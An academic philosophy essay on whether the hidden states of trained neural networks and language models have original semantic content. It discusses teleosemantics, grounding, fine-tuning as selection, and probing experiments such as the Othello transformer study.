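Dretske's proposal is also difficult to apply to networks for another reason. He held that a state indicates something only if, given the background conditions, that thing has probability 1 whenever the state occurs. Backpropagation changes weights in response to errors, so a network that made no errors during the learning period would learn nothing. We could count only the end of training, but many networks still get some of their training examples wrong when training stops.

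### Good conditions and asymmetric dependence

Christiansen and Chater, following Fodor, argue that we can't use clear cases to determine what a pattern means, because we can't identify the clear cases until we know what the concept is. Night is a bad time for recognizing people, so someone who counted only clear cases would ignore the shadows and conclude that P means *person*. But night is a very good time for detecting people or patterns of shadows. If P meant that, the network would be making an error when it didn't respond to a shadow in daylight, and the cause would be too much light.

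Fodor's own solution does not rely on good conditions. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content*, he published it in 1987 and refined it in 1990. He called the key idea asymmetric dependence. A state means *person* if it responds to people and would not respond to anything else unless it responded to people. Our network might learn to ignore shadows and still respond to people, but if it stopped responding to people, it would presumably stop responding to shadows too. The response to shadows therefore depends on the response to people, but not the other way round, so P means *person*.

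The main objection is that nobody knows how to evaluate these conditionals. Countless changes to the weights would stop the network responding to people, and some of them would leave its response to shadows intact. Suppose also that the network works by detecting upright silhouettes. Its responses to people and to shadows would then both depend on its response to silhouettes, so the theory would give P the content *silhouette*, and responding to a shadow would not be an error.

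Shea's *Representational Development Need Not Be Explicable-By-Content* finds a similar result for newborn babies, who prefer to look at moving shapes laid out roughly like a face. If there is any asymmetry here, the babies' ability to detect faces depends on their ability to detect blobs. Fodor also had doubts, and called the claim that content reduces to information "the most deniable thesis of my bundle".

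Shea also applies the theory to NETtalk, whose vowel cluster correlates with certain letter shapes too. He thinks the correlation with shapes depends on the correlation with vowels, because the network would not have acquired the correlation with shapes if distinguishing vowels had not helped it choose the right sound. This is plausible, but it is a claim about why training produced the cluster. If his conditional is true only because of the training history, we may as well let that history determine the content directly.

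### Content from function

Natural selection favoured hearts that pumped blood, so pumping is the heart's function and the thumping noise it makes is a side effect. A damaged heart that can't pump still has that function, which is why we can call it defective. Teleosemantics explains error in the same way. A state can be about something that is absent at the time if the state, or the mechanism that produces it, has a function involving that thing and has failed to perform it.

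If a state gets its content from its function, that content is original only if the function doesn't come from anybody's intentions. Most teleosemanticists therefore hold that a thing's function is what it or earlier things of its type were selected for. They disagree about how functions determine content.

Dretske's later theory keeps his idea of indication. A state represents people if some process recruited it to cause a movement because it indicated people. It only has to indicate them during recruitment, so it can be wrong later. Dretske saw that this often leaves more than one candidate for what a state represents. Some ocean bacteria contain tiny magnets that pull them down towards sediment with little oxygen, where they thrive. A bar magnet held above them leads them upward to their deaths. They have made a mistake if the magnets' function is to indicate low oxygen, but not if it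 is to indicate the direction of the local magnetic field.

In 1986 Dretske responded by requiring that a creature be able to learn any number of new ways to detect the same distant thing. Its state then could not represent a fixed list of nearer causes. The philosopher Barry Loewer pointed out that a creature stops learning when it dies, so the list is eventually complete. A network also stops learning when its trainer freezes its weights. Dretske later dropped the requirement for content in general but kept it for the kind of content that explains behaviour.

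Ruth Millikan denies that anything can have the function of carrying correlational information. A correlation holds across many cases, and one person's visual system can't have the function of ensuring that other people's visual systems respond to red only when red is present. This objection is weaker against a trained network. Training usually reduces the average error over many examples, so it affects how reliably the network's own states correlate with something, not how other systems behave. Karen Neander's version avoids the objection in another way. As *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) summarizes it, a perceptual state has content when it has the function of being reliably produced by a feature of the environment.

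In Millikan's own theory, the content of a state is the condition that had to hold for its "consumer", the system that uses it, to perform its function in the way it did in the past. In the photograph network, the consumer of P is whatever lies between the hidden layer and the output. During training, it turned patterns in P into the output "person", which was correct because there was a person in the picture. P therefore means that there is a person. When shadows produce a pattern in P at night, the consumer still outputs "person", but no person is there. That is an error even though the network is generalizing exactly as its weights determine.

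### Shea's task functions

Shea has defended two theories that count learning as a source of functions. On the earlier one, "infotel semantics", a state carries many kinds of correlational information, and its content is whichever of these explains why evolution or training made the system behave as it does. According to Shea, NETtalk's hidden patterns at first correlated with many things and represented none of them. They came to represent vowels and consonants once the network used that distinction to find the right sounds.

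In 2018 he proposed that content depends on "task functions". An outcome is a task function of a system if it meets two conditions:

- The system produces the outcome robustly, which means in response to a range of different inputs and in a range of relevant external circumstances.
- The system produces it now because of the consequences that such outcomes had in the past, through natural selection, learning from feedback or the survival of an organism. Alternatively, somebody designed the system to produce it.

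An internal state represents a thing if its correlation or structural correspondence with that thing helps explain how the system achieves such an outcome. Shea does not appeal to design to explain original content, because a designer's intentions already have content.

The robustness requirement excludes systems that merely pass on a signal. A rifle's firing pin moves whenever somebody pulls the trigger, but we gain nothing by saying that it represents the trigger. The photograph network gives the same output for people in many poses and at many distances, although their pixels have little in common. If it did this only for its training photographs, memorization could explain its success, and the case that it represents people would be much weaker. On this theory, accuracy on new examples is therefore evidence of representation as well as a measure of association.

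### Whether gradient descent is selection

The horse network was trained by gradient descent, which reduces a measure of error called the loss. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* describes training as a form of artificial selection, in which a configuration of weights gets its function from its role in minimizing the loss.

The analogy with natural selection is inexact. Organisms vary, and those with useful traits leave more offspring, whereas gradient descent usually adjusts a single network that has no rivals or offspring. When the horse network's output was too low, the weight from its first hidden unit rose from 1 to about 1.15 without another value, such as 0.85, being tried and rejected. An engineer could instead make 100 copies of the network, change their weights at random, keep the ten with the lowest loss, and repeat with copies of those ten. That would clearly be selection, but most networks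 don't learn this way.

A theory that requires variants to compete and reproduce would exclude gradient descent. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, there is no agreement on how far to extend the notion of selection to learned states. Justin Garson has argued that selection can occur without copying, as long as some things are retained and others are not. Gradient descent fits this looser definition quite well, since it keeps changing weights that contribute to the error and leaves the others alone.

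The definition of function can't be too loose, however. Larry Wright proposed in the 1970s that Z is the function of X if Z results from X and X is there because it results in Z. But suppose a man grips an electrified pole and the current stops him from letting go. His grip persists because it lets the current through him, so by Wright's definition, letting the current through is the function of his grip, which is absurd.

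The current in the pole keeps the man's hand in place, but nothing in the process distinguishes better results from worse ones. Gradient descent, by contrast, compares each output with a target, and the difference determines the size and direction of the correction. The final weights are there because of how their effects compared with a standard. A theory of error seems to need this from selection, and it's hard to see why the theory should also require unsuccessful competitors. Shea hardly needs to settle that question, because he accepts learning from feedback as a source of functions in its own right.

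Training retains weights but not activation patterns, which last only while the network processes an input. So if training gives anything a function directly, it must give one to the weights. A pattern gets its function from the weights, even if that pattern never occurred in training. Millikan makes the same point about honeybees, which indicate the direction of nectar by the angle of their dance. A dance at an angle no bee has used before still has the function of sending other bees in the corresponding direction, because it belongs to a system that bees evolved to use.

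*The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* (2026) raises a more general difficulty. Teleosemantics explains what gives a state its content within an organized system, but it assumes that the system already uses the state in the organized way that makes it a candidate for selection. The origin of that use is less mysterious in networks than it may be in the first animals with representations. An engineer supplies the layers and connections, and gradient descent adjusts the weights that produce a hidden pattern together with the weights that use it, so the pattern and its use develop together. There may be no exact step at which the pattern begins to represent anything, but the same is true of many biological functions.

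### Which effect training selects for

Even if gradient descent counts as selection, we have to say which effect explains the weights. Some of a network's correlations were present in its random starting weights, and others are side effects of changes that reduced the loss for another reason. P's correlation with people matters only if it helped produce the weights. One way to investigate this is to retrain the network from the same starting weights on the same photographs, but with the "person" labels shuffled. If P still forms, the labels were not responsible for it.

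The labels can also help with Christiansen and Chater's objection. Suppose the training set had included a photograph of a person-shaped shadow, and that the network gave it an output of 0.9. Take a hidden unit with an activation of 0.8 and a learning rate of 0.5. If the labeller marked only people, the target is 0, and the delta rule changes the weight from that unit to the output by

0.5 × (0 − 0.9) × 0.8 = −0.36

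If the labeller marked people and patterns of shadows, the target is 1, and the change is

0.5 × (1 − 0.9) × 0.8 = +0.04

The same output from the same network is a large error in one case and nearly correct in the other. So the feedback, rather than the network's tendency to generalize, determines what counts as correct.

A fair objection is that no such photograph was in the training set, so the two labellers would have made exactly the same corrections. A teleosemanticist can reply that the disjunctive content still doesn't help explain the training. People in the photographs caused the labeller to write "person", and those labels changed the weights, but shadows caused none of the labels. This is a good reason to exclude *person or pattern of shadows*, but it doesn't exclude *upright silhouette*, since every person in the photographs may have had one. A training history can therefore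 make error possible without determining a single content. Separating properties that coincided throughout training requires further experiments.

### The loss and the designer's aim

The designer's aim and the loss can set different standards. Suppose 20 of the 400 photographs labelled "person" actually show shop-window mannequins. The designer wanted a detector of people, and by that standard the network is wrong whenever it puts a mannequin in P. But training rewarded it for putting those 20 in P, and those rewards partly shaped its weights.

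The loss is a better basis for original content than the designer's aim. That aim affected the weights only through the photographs, the labels and the loss, so any part of it that didn't shape these can't explain why the network works as it does. If we use the aim to determine the content anyway, the content is derived, like that of the "hooves" unit.

The loss also has a serious limitation, because it is only a calculation on numbers. In the Rumelhart network, the calculation was the same whether the outputs described a canary or an electrician. By itself, the loss can only give the weights the function of producing certain numbers in response to others. To connect that function to people or canaries, we also have to consider what determined the targets. In the photograph network, people in front of a camera determined the targets through a labeller who could recognize people, whereas the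 Rumelhart network's targets came from a programmer's table.

Shea says that NETtalk's output units represent speech sounds because the modeller interpreted them that way and measured error accordingly. If the output has its content only because of that interpretation, the hidden layer's function of helping to find the right sound seems to depend on it too. His case for original content would be stronger if he appealed to the source of the training targets, since they described how people pronounce English words.

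Williams thinks next-token training sets only the goal of producing probable text. The loss doesn't distinguish a true sentence from a false one that is just as probable in the training data. Mallory reaches a similar result in *Teleosemantics for neural word embeddings* for the vectors that an earlier kind of language model assigns to words. He applies Millikan's theory to one algorithm in detail and concludes that these vectors describe the contexts in which words appear. So a learned function can make a vector correct or incorrect about words without making it about the things that words stand for.

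Functions can change, though. Penguins' flippers descend from wings that evolved for flight, but flight is no longer their function. *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors* (2024) gives the example of Play-Doh, which began as a wallpaper cleaner and became a toy once its makers sold it and improved it as one. If they had kept refining it only for cleaning, using it as a toy would not have given it a new function. Likewise, a language model doesn't acquire a new function just because people use it to answer questions, but further training might give it one. Williams thinks that fine-tuning tends to select against false answers because they are false.

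### Swampman and copied weights

If history determines content, two systems can be physically identical although only one of them represents anything. In the best-known example, published by Donald Davidson in 1987, lightning strikes a swamp and happens to produce an exact duplicate of a human being. This "Swampman" walks and talks like the original but has no past. *The Dilemma of Ahistorical Teleosemantics* (2023) uses "standard teleosemantics" for theories that explain representation by biological function, and biological function by history. On such theories, none of Swampman's states is about anything. *Making AI Intelligible* (2024) calls this "an arguably bad result". The philosopher Rosa Cao adds that historical theories fit poorly with the practice of cognitive science, where researchers attribute representations freely.

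When an engineer copies a trained network's weights to another machine, the copy has no training history of its own. But its weights have their values because the original's weights did, and the original's weights had those values because of the values' effects in training. A copied gene has a function for the same kind of reason, so a historical theory can allow that the copy's patterns have the same content as the original's.

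According to standard teleosemantics, if a computer set a network's weights at random and happened to duplicate a trained network exactly, the duplicate's activation patterns would have no content, even though they would be the same as the trained network's and pass the same probes. Such a duplicate is extremely unlikely, even for a network as small as the horse network, which has 11 adjustable numbers: six weights into the hidden layer, two from it to the output, and three constants. If each number is stored in 16 bits and every bit is set at random, the probability of getting any particular network is 1 in 2¹⁷⁶, or about 1 in 10⁵³.

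The horse network is in much the same position, because its starting weights were invented for the arithmetic and do not come from any experience of horses.

Suppose two networks have random weights, and one responds to people while the other responds to people and shadows. Nobody designed or trained the second network to do anything, so there seems to be no standard by which its response to shadows is a mistake. Shea similarly argues that a newly created swamp creature would have no representations. As Landau and Keren explain, he thinks it would begin to have them once it had interacted with its environment and learned from feedback. His theory therefore avoids the result that Swampman could live and learn for fifty years without a thought about anything.

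This reply does not apply to a network with frozen weights, which can run for years without learning anything. But such a network could still be a product of selection. If an engineer generated a million random networks, tested them all on labelled photographs and kept the one that best distinguished photographs with people from those without, that network would have been selected for its accuracy, in the ordinary sense of the word, even though its weights had never changed.

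The objection is stronger as a point about evidence. Researchers can probe and alter a network without knowing where its weights came from, and the chance duplicate would give them the same results as the trained original. If content depends on history, no experiment on the finished network can establish that content by itself. Researchers would also need to know what data the network learned from, where the targets came from and what loss the training reduced. For many commercial models, only the developer has those records.

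## Whether a link through human text is the right kind of link

A language model is trained mostly on text, along with people's judgements of its answers. Dogs and thunderstorms affect the model only through what people write about them. If training history helps to determine content, we need to know whether such an indirect history can make a hidden-layer pattern be about dogs, or only about the word "dog" and the words that occur near it.

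### The octopus

Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argue in *Climbing towards NLU* (2020) that a system can't learn meaning from text alone. They imagine two English speakers stranded on neighbouring islands who exchange messages over an underwater telegraph cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and has never seen the islands, but it learns the statistical patterns in the signals. Then it cuts the cable and starts answering the castaways.

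Bender and Koller thought the octopus would give itself away when someone asked about objects it had never seen, such as how to build a coconut catapult. But language models often answer such questions plausibly, as Coelho Mollo and Millière note, so they consider a version of the story in which the castaways might never notice that the octopus has replaced one of them in the conversation. Even then, the octopus's signals seem to mean only what the castaways read into them.

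This intuition is weaker evidence about hidden patterns. Bender and Koller define meaning as a relation between an expression and what someone intends to communicate with it, and it is natural to deny that the octopus intends to communicate anything about coconuts. But a state inside the octopus could be about coconuts without any such intention. The octopus also has an indirect link to coconuts. If they had been rotten, the castaways would have sent different messages and the octopus would have learned different patterns. The story includes no argument that this link is the wrong kind.

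### A proof about learning from form

In *Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form*, William Merrill, Yoav Goldberg and colleagues (2021) tried to replace intuition with mathematics. Their learner gets more help than ordinary text would provide. It can query whether any two expressions have the same value in any context it chooses, and the answer is always truthful. After finitely many queries, it must produce a representation of each expression. A second program, which can't make queries, must then use two of these representations to determine whether the expressions have the same value in a given context.

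The learner can succeed if the value of an expression never depends on its context. In simple arithmetic, for example, it can go through the expressions in a fixed order and represent each one by the first expression with the same value. If "4" comes before "1+3" and "2+2", the learner represents all three as "4".

The task can become impossible if values depend on context. Suppose each context sets a number n, and the expression "small" is true when n is less than a limit M, which the learner can't see. In one language M is infinite, so "small" always has the same value as "true". The learner asks about various contexts, up to n = 1,000, and the two expressions match every time. In a language where M is 1,001, it would have asked the same questions, received the same answers and built the same representations. The second program must therefore give the same verdict about n = 2,000 for both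 languages, and that verdict is wrong for one of them.

The proof requires success in every context and for every language in the class. Nobody meets this standard for a natural language. Direct observation wouldn't help much, because a learner who could see whether "small" was true in each context would also run out of observations before ruling out every finite M. The result is a limit on finite evidence at least as much as on text. The limit may be less severe in practice, since Coelho Mollo and Millière cite a 2024 finding by Merrill and colleagues that language models can learn entailments between sentences from the statistics of which sentences occur together.

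In any case, the theorems concern richness. A learner that represents "2+2" as "4" has recorded which expressions are equal, and we could reinterpret those expressions as we reinterpreted the Rumelhart network. So even if the learner succeeded completely, its representations might not be about numbers.

### Five notions of grounding

Coelho Mollo and Millière, whose paper appeared in its final form in February 2026, think that people use "grounding" for several different relations and that only one of them matters here. Their revised text distinguishes five. For a system's representation of the word "dog", they are:

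| Kind of grounding | What it connects the representation to |
|---|---|
| referential | dogs |
| sensorimotor | the system's own sensory or motor representations, such as an image of a dog |
| relational | representations of other words, such as "pet" and "furry" |
| communicative | another speaker's use of "dog", when the two make sure they mean the same thing |
| epistemic | stored information about dogs, for instance in a database |

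Each of these kinds of grounding, except referential grounding, connects one representation to another, so we would still have to ask where the other representation gets its content. They allow an exception for words like "and", whose meaning may consist entirely in the inferences they permit. This also counts against Harnad's solution, because linking "dog" to a visual image helps only if something already makes that image an image of dogs.

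However, Harnad's requirement is better understood as one about learning. According to *Category Learning, Turing Testing, LLMs & Symbol Grounding* (2025), a system has to learn some categories directly, through sensorimotor trial and error, before it can learn others from words. Studies of dictionaries suggest that as few as 1,000 content words may be enough to define all the rest. Someone who has learned those words directly could learn the others from definitions, even ones written by a language model, but a model that learned only from text has learned no words directly.

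The dictionary argument supports the claim that some words must get their meaning from something other than definitions, but it doesn't show that whoever uses the definitions must also have encountered the things those words stand for. If one system can encounter these things and pass the results to another, the model's complete reliance on text is not yet a reason to deny that it has content.

### Testimony

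*The Vector Grounding Problem* proposes two conditions for grounding, both familiar from teleosemantics. A state must carry information about a thing through some causal chain, and a selection process must have given it the function of carrying that information.

To show that language models can meet the informational condition, Coelho Mollo and Millière point out that text carries a lot of information about the world. Even the order of words can reflect the order of events, as in "Veni, vidi, vici". People also rely on other people's words to think about things they haven't encountered. Few of us have had any contact with enriched uranium, but we can still think about it because others have spoken or written about it. On their view, a language model is a further link in the same chain of testimony.

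How a state came to have content is a separate question from whether it has that content without an interpreter. A model may depend on human writers to acquire content and still not need human readers for its states to have it. Content can therefore be original, meaning that it doesn't depend on an interpreter, even if the system needed help to acquire it.

The comparison with uranium is imperfect because someone who reads about uranium has already seen metals and felt heat. In a 2026 post for the Brains Blog, Coelho Mollo and Millière accept that language models differ substantially from the biological case because they depend completely on intermediaries. The informational condition is also very easy to meet, since text carries information about spelling conventions and keyboard layouts as well as about dogs. The argument therefore depends mainly on selection.

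### Fine-tuning as selection

Next-token prediction seems to select only for information about text. The main argument for content therefore concerns a later stage, when people compare a model's answers and further training makes the preferred kind more likely. Suppose the judges always choose the answer with fewer falsehoods. One method, direct preference optimization, adjusts the weights to reduce

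−ln σ(β[ln(p₁/q₁) − ln(p₂/q₂)])

where p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities that the model now gives to the preferred and the rejected answer, q₁ and q₂ are the probabilities it gave them before this stage, and σ is the sigmoid function. The constant β determines how closely the model has to keep to its earlier behaviour.

Suppose we ask for the capital of Australia, and the model at first gives "Canberra" a probability of 0.3 and "Sydney" a probability of 0.6. With β = 1, the loss starts at 0.69. If training changes the probabilities to 0.5 and 0.4, the loss falls to 0.34. If the judge had preferred "Sydney", the same change would have raised the loss to 1.25.

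A judge who knows the answer prefers "Canberra" because Canberra is the capital, so a fact about Australia helps determine the weights. According to Coelho Mollo and Millière, the internal states that help the model give true answers acquire the function of tracking the relevant facts. Such a state can misrepresent those facts, which is why a model that sometimes makes things up can still have content.

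Grindrod objected to this argument in 2024 because he found it odd that such a marginal procedure could determine whether a model has content, when pre-training produces most of what makes these models impressive. Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that impressive output and content are separate matters, since quite simple animals have states with content.

The reply is fair, but it leaves open what fine-tuning selects. Pre-training may already have produced a pattern that distinguishes Canberra from other cities, and the judges' choices may only have made the model more likely to use it. A theory on which functions explain why something persists can allow for this, as it did for Play-Doh, but it then gives content only to patterns that persisted because of the judges' choices. Coelho Mollo and Millière accept a limit of this kind. They say that if pre-training alone happened to produce exactly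 the weights of a fine-tuned model, the states that preference tuning grounded in the original would be ungrounded in the duplicate.

These patterns are hard to identify. Quigley and Maynard (2026), in *A Framework for Auditing Grounding Claims*, distinguish whether a mechanism contributes to success now from whether training retained it because of that contribution. Switching the mechanism off can answer the first question, but the second requires controls on the system's history. They audited an agent in a toy grid world and a set of pretrained word vectors. In both cases they found evidence that the mechanism contributes now, but could not establish why training had retained it. For a fine-tuned model, one useful control would be to repeat the preference training with the judges' choices shuffled.

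### Prediction alone

Coelho Mollo and Millière argue more tentatively that pre-training can be enough in some domains. There are many more possible descriptions than situations to describe. If people could express each of 100 facts in 1,000 ways, a model could either memorize 100,000 sentences or store the 100 facts and some general rules for phrasing them. The facts and rules take up much less room, so training should favour states that track what the sentences describe.

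Their best example is a small transformer that learned from records of Othello games and developed patterns corresponding to the state of the board. They recognize that games are a special case because a game's rules and pieces are fixed.

The immediate cause of a sentence in ordinary text is usually what its writer believed or wanted to say. In stories, dragons regularly breathe fire, guard treasure and fear certain heroes. A model saves just as much space by storing these regularities as by storing the habits of crocodiles. Saving space therefore can't by itself explain why the crocodile pattern would be about crocodiles rather than about what people write.

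### Borrowed selection

Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’?*, accepts that training is a form of selection and that a causal chain runs from the world through text to the weights, but objects that the selection has the wrong source. A frog whose detectors fire at shadows instead of flies goes hungry, so flies help determine which detectors survive. In preference training, a judge compares an answer with her own beliefs, and the model receives only a score. Cojocariu concludes that the model borrows its connection to the world from the judge.

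A chemistry student's knowledge of uranium can have a similar history. She keeps the answers her teacher marks as correct, without any feedback from uranium itself. Cojocariu could reply that the student had a lot of experience of the world before she studied chemistry. But then his objection to the language model would rest on its lack of earlier experience rather than on borrowed selection, and would amount to Harnad's requirement that some learning be direct.

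Cojocariu also distinguishes causal ancestry from causal coupling. The frog's detector responds while the fly is present and stops when the fly is gone, whereas fires are only remote causes of a model's pattern for "fire". He imagines settlers who take a language model to Mars. As they adapt to weaker gravity and a lethal atmosphere, they start to use words such as "heavy" and "outside" differently. The model keeps generating advice to step outside for fresh air until someone trains it on text from Mars.

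The model is out of date, but this doesn't show that its states lack content. A person who knew nothing about Mars might give the same bad advice, and we would say that they were wrong about Mars. Our thoughts about Julius Caesar are about him even though they don't vary with anything he does now. So content in general doesn't require present coupling, although a system's most basic states might.

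The distinction between acquiring content with help and having it only for an interpreter answers part of the charge that models borrow their content, but it doesn't answer Cojocariu's deeper claim that grounding is an organism's experience of its world. He thinks a cat has such experience of a mouse without any representation that could be correct or incorrect. If he is right, language models lack something important that cats have, but it is not semantic content as this debate usually defines it.

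### Reference through a language community

In *Do Language Models' Words Refer?* (2024), Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen suggest a route to reference that doesn't depend on fine-tuning. They draw on the externalist view that words can refer through the history of their use. For example, many people know the mathematician Giuseppe Peano only as the discoverer of axioms that Richard Dedekind discovered first. These people still refer to Peano when they use his name, because they got it through a chain of speakers that leads back to him.

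A language model gets the name "Peano" from the same chain. If ants happened to trace the name in the sand, the marks would have no such history. Mandelkern and Linzen conclude that the history of the text may be enough for a model's words to refer. One could object that a speaker must also intend to use a name as others do, and it is unclear whether a model can have that intention.

Even if a language model's words refer to things, we can't conclude that its hidden patterns do. When a photocopier copies "Peano was born in 1858", the words on the new page are about Peano. The charge on the copier's drum helped produce those words, but it corresponds only to light and dark areas of the original page.

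The argument is most plausible for the vector that a model looks up for each token before any other processing. This vector stands in for the token wherever the token occurs, so we might regard it as another way of spelling the name. Later layers produce patterns that depend on the rest of the text, and we can't learn what those patterns represent from the history of the name. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue in the other direction, from the content of internal states to the meaning of the words those states help produce.

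Paperno (2026), in *Frege in the (Residual) Stream*, suggests that language models encode both what an expression refers to and its sense, Frege's term for the way it presents its referent. If "Peano" and "the author of *Formulario mathematico*" produced similar patterns in a later layer, that would be some evidence that the model groups expressions by their referent. We would still need to explain what connects the group to Peano himself.

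### Adding images

If the telegraph cable also carried photographs, the octopus could learn which pictures tend to accompany the signal for "coconut". A sceptic could still say that it had only learned how one set of signals correlates with another.

A linear map, which is a table of weights, can turn a word's vector into something close to an image model's vector for the corresponding object. Anders Søgaard has proposed that such a correspondence can provide reference. *A Critique of Cross-modal Vector Space Alignment for Capturing Referential Semantics* (2023) disputes that it would give a system referential semantics. Of the five notions, the map supplies sensorimotor grounding, because it connects one representation to another.

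Coelho Mollo and Millière take a similar view of CLIP, a model that learned to match pictures with captions. Training made the vectors for a picture and its caption more alike, and the vectors for mismatched pairs less alike. They doubt that this training gave CLIP's states any function beyond matching.

That verdict is hard to reconcile with their argument from fine-tuning. A caption usually mentions a zebra because there was a zebra in the picture, just as a judge prefers "Canberra" because Canberra is the capital. If the judge's choice can give training a standard that depends on the world, the caption should too. The case for CLIP may even be stronger, since light from the zebra also produced the picture.

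*Vision-and-Language Training Helps Deploy Taxonomic Knowledge but Does Not Fundamentally Change It* (Qin, Varghese and colleagues, 2025) compared text-only models with counterparts also trained on images. The counterparts often did better on written questions that required knowledge of categories, such as that dogs are animals. Further tests found no significant difference in the knowledge itself, so the image training seemed to improve how the models used it.

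*Large Language Models without Grounding Recover Non-Sensorimotor but Not Sensorimotor Features of Human Concepts* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) compares models' ratings of about 4,400 words with people's. The ratings matched best on features that have little to do with the senses, less well on sensory features and worst on features involving movement. Models with visual training matched people better on visual features, but this comparison is less controlled because the models also differed in other ways.

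Both studies are better evidence about how rich a model's representations are than about whether they refer to things in the world. Someone blind from birth may know less than a sighted person about how colours look, but can still talk about red. Likewise, a text-only model's poorer match with human ratings doesn't prove that its patterns are only about words.

### Training on action

A robot's body makes little difference if the language model only translates requests into commands for separate software. In their 2026 post, Coelho Mollo and Millière deny that such a model gains any new ability to refer just because another part of the system moves. They are more interested in vision-language-action models, such as Google's Gemini Robotics and Physical Intelligence's π series, which learn from combinations of images, language, bodily states and movements. Training these models can favour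 internal states because they help the robot act successfully.

The loss determines how directly the world selects a network's weights. Suppose a robot learns by imitating a person who guides its hand to a mug 30 centimetres away. If the robot predicts 33 centimetres, the error is 3 centimetres, whether a hand in that position would grasp the mug or knock it over. If the robot also learns from the results of its own attempts, the feedback depends on whether it picks up the mug. The mug then helps determine which weights survive, much as flies do for the frog's detectors. Cojocariu's complaint about borrowed selection would no longer apply to the robot's patterns for mugs, though its patterns for uranium would still come from text.

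## Whether the network uses the pattern as a representation

The robot's pattern for a mug helps determine where its hand goes. But a hidden layer can carry information that has no effect on anything the network does. Suppose an engineer adds a third hidden unit to the horse network, with a weight of 4 from the "swims" input, weights of 0 from the other inputs, a constant of −2 and no connection to the output. Its activation is 0.88 for animals that swim and 0.12 for animals that don't. A probe on the layer could perfectly distinguish animals that swim from those that don't, yet we could set the unit to any value without changing the network's output.

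The unit represents swimming on the loosest concept of representation that Baker and colleagues describe, because it carries information about swimming. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* observes that if carrying information were enough, nothing special would prevent language models from representing the world. But only someone who inspects the unit can benefit from the information it carries. If the unit had the wrong value for some animal, that wouldn't make any of the network's answers wrong, so what the unit represents can't explain the network's successes or failures.

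Baker and colleagues also distinguish between whether information is useful, whether it is in a usable format, and whether the brain actually uses it. The retina's signals contain useful information about which object is in view, but the brain has to process them much further to make that information usable. A rat's brain might carry easily readable information about the texture of a maze's walls that doesn't help the rat find food. Information that is both useful and easy to read can still go unused.

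### Ramsey's relay argument

The philosopher William Ramsey argued in 1997 that even hidden units that affect the output need not be representations. He developed the argument in his book *Representation Reconsidered* (2007), where he asked what job a state must do to count as a representation.

A street lamp with a light sensor turns on at dusk because the sensor's resistance rises, which closes a switch. This explains the lamp without our having to say that the sensor represents darkness. On Ramsey's view, a hidden unit that only responds to a condition and passes on the effect is the same kind of relay. He concluded in 1997 that connectionist explanations would lose nothing if we stopped calling hidden units and weights representations.

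If Ramsey is right, showing that a change in a pattern changes the output is not enough to show use, since changing the sensor would also change the lamp. He did accept that a state can represent something as part of an internal model or map that the system uses in place of the thing itself. This is close to the structural correspondences that Williams requires a system to exploit.

In 2000, Daniel Haybron defended the connectionists' way of explaining networks. He argued that we can explain a network's behaviour by selected information stored in it, and that such explanations are informative. He was responding to the worry that no particular piece of information could be responsible for a particular output, because the same weights store many pieces at once.

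Another reply is that a hidden pattern's effect often depends on which other units are active, while the lamp's sensor has only one effect. In the Rumelhart network, the canary's pattern leads to *fly* when the "can" unit is active, *wings* when the "has" unit is active and *yellow* when the "is" unit is active. Saying that the pattern stands for canaries summarizes these effects better than a list would. Ramsey could answer that a relay with several switches is still a relay, and there may be no sharp line between relays and representations. But the more ways a pattern combines with others, the longer it takes to describe it as a relay, while a description of its content stays short.

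### Harding's three criteria

*Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* (Harding, 2023) proposes three criteria for saying that a network's patterns represent a property, and an experiment to test each one. The criteria are relative to a task, defined as a set of inputs and a measure of how good the outputs are.

| Criterion | Experiment | Result that supports the claim |
|---|---|---|
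| Information: the patterns carry information about the property | train a probe | the probe succeeds on new inputs |
| Use: the network uses this information for the task | make the property harder to read from the pattern, and leave other information alone | the output gets worse in the expected way |
| Misrepresentation: a pattern could be wrong about the property | choose an input on which the network fails, and change the pattern to carry the correct value | the output improves in the expected way |

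The phrase "in the expected way" partly answers Ramsey's point. Suppose a model continues "the man with the children" with "is" 99% of the time and "are" 1% of the time. If we make the subject's grammatical number unreadable and the probabilities become 50% each, we have evidence that the model was using number to choose the verb. If they become 99% for "was" and 1% for "were", the output has changed but we have no such evidence.

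Harding illustrates the last criterion with BERT, a language model. Suppose BERT wrongly judges "John danced waltzes across the room" to be ungrammatical, and a researcher suspects that it has misrepresented "waltzes" as a verb. The researcher changes the activation pattern until probes classify the word as a noun. If BERT then gives the sentence a higher probability of being grammatical, the original pattern misrepresented the word. If the judgement stays the same, the error probably has another cause.

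Nobody knows exactly how the later layers use a pattern, so an edit to the pattern that changes one probe's output might not affect those layers. Harding therefore requires the edit to change the output of every plausible probe, which in practice means training several.

Some philosophers think two criteria are enough. *Representation in large language models* (2025) leaves out the third, misrepresentation, on the grounds that representation and misrepresentation alone do not explain anything. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) calls it redundant for its purposes. Researchers can show that a network uses some information without observing an error. But a state that couldn't be incorrect would not have semantic content, so anyone who claims that a pattern has content still needs the third criterion.

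Harding lets the researcher specify the task and deliberately sets aside the grounding problem. *Representation in large language models* objects that a general account should not depend on a task the researcher chooses. This dependence is harmless in an experiment, but it limits what can be concluded. If something is the network's task only because the researcher describes it that way, a pattern could meet all three criteria and still have only derived content.

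### Editing the board in an Othello model

*Emergent World Representations* (Li, Hopkins and colleagues, 2022) reports the best-known experiment on whether a network uses a pattern as a representation. The experiment used Othello, a two-player game on an eight-by-eight board that starts with four discs in the centre. Each move must trap one or more of the opponent's discs in a straight line between the new disc and another of the player's own. The trapped discs then change colour.

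Li and colleagues trained an eight-layer transformer on 20 million games made up of random legal moves. The model received each game only as a list of squares, such as E6, without the rules or a picture of the board, and learned to predict the next square. On new games, its most probable move was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training. To check that the model hadn't just memorized games, they picked one of the four possible opening moves and trained another model without any games that began with it. That model's error rate was 0.02%.

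The list of squares doesn't include the colours of the discs, which can change many times in a game. Li and colleagues trained probes to tell from the activation patterns whether each square was black, white or empty. Linear probes were wrong at least 20% of the time, not much better than the rate of about 27% on an untrained network. Probes with a hidden layer were wrong only 1.7% of the time at the best layer, compared with about 25% on the untrained network.

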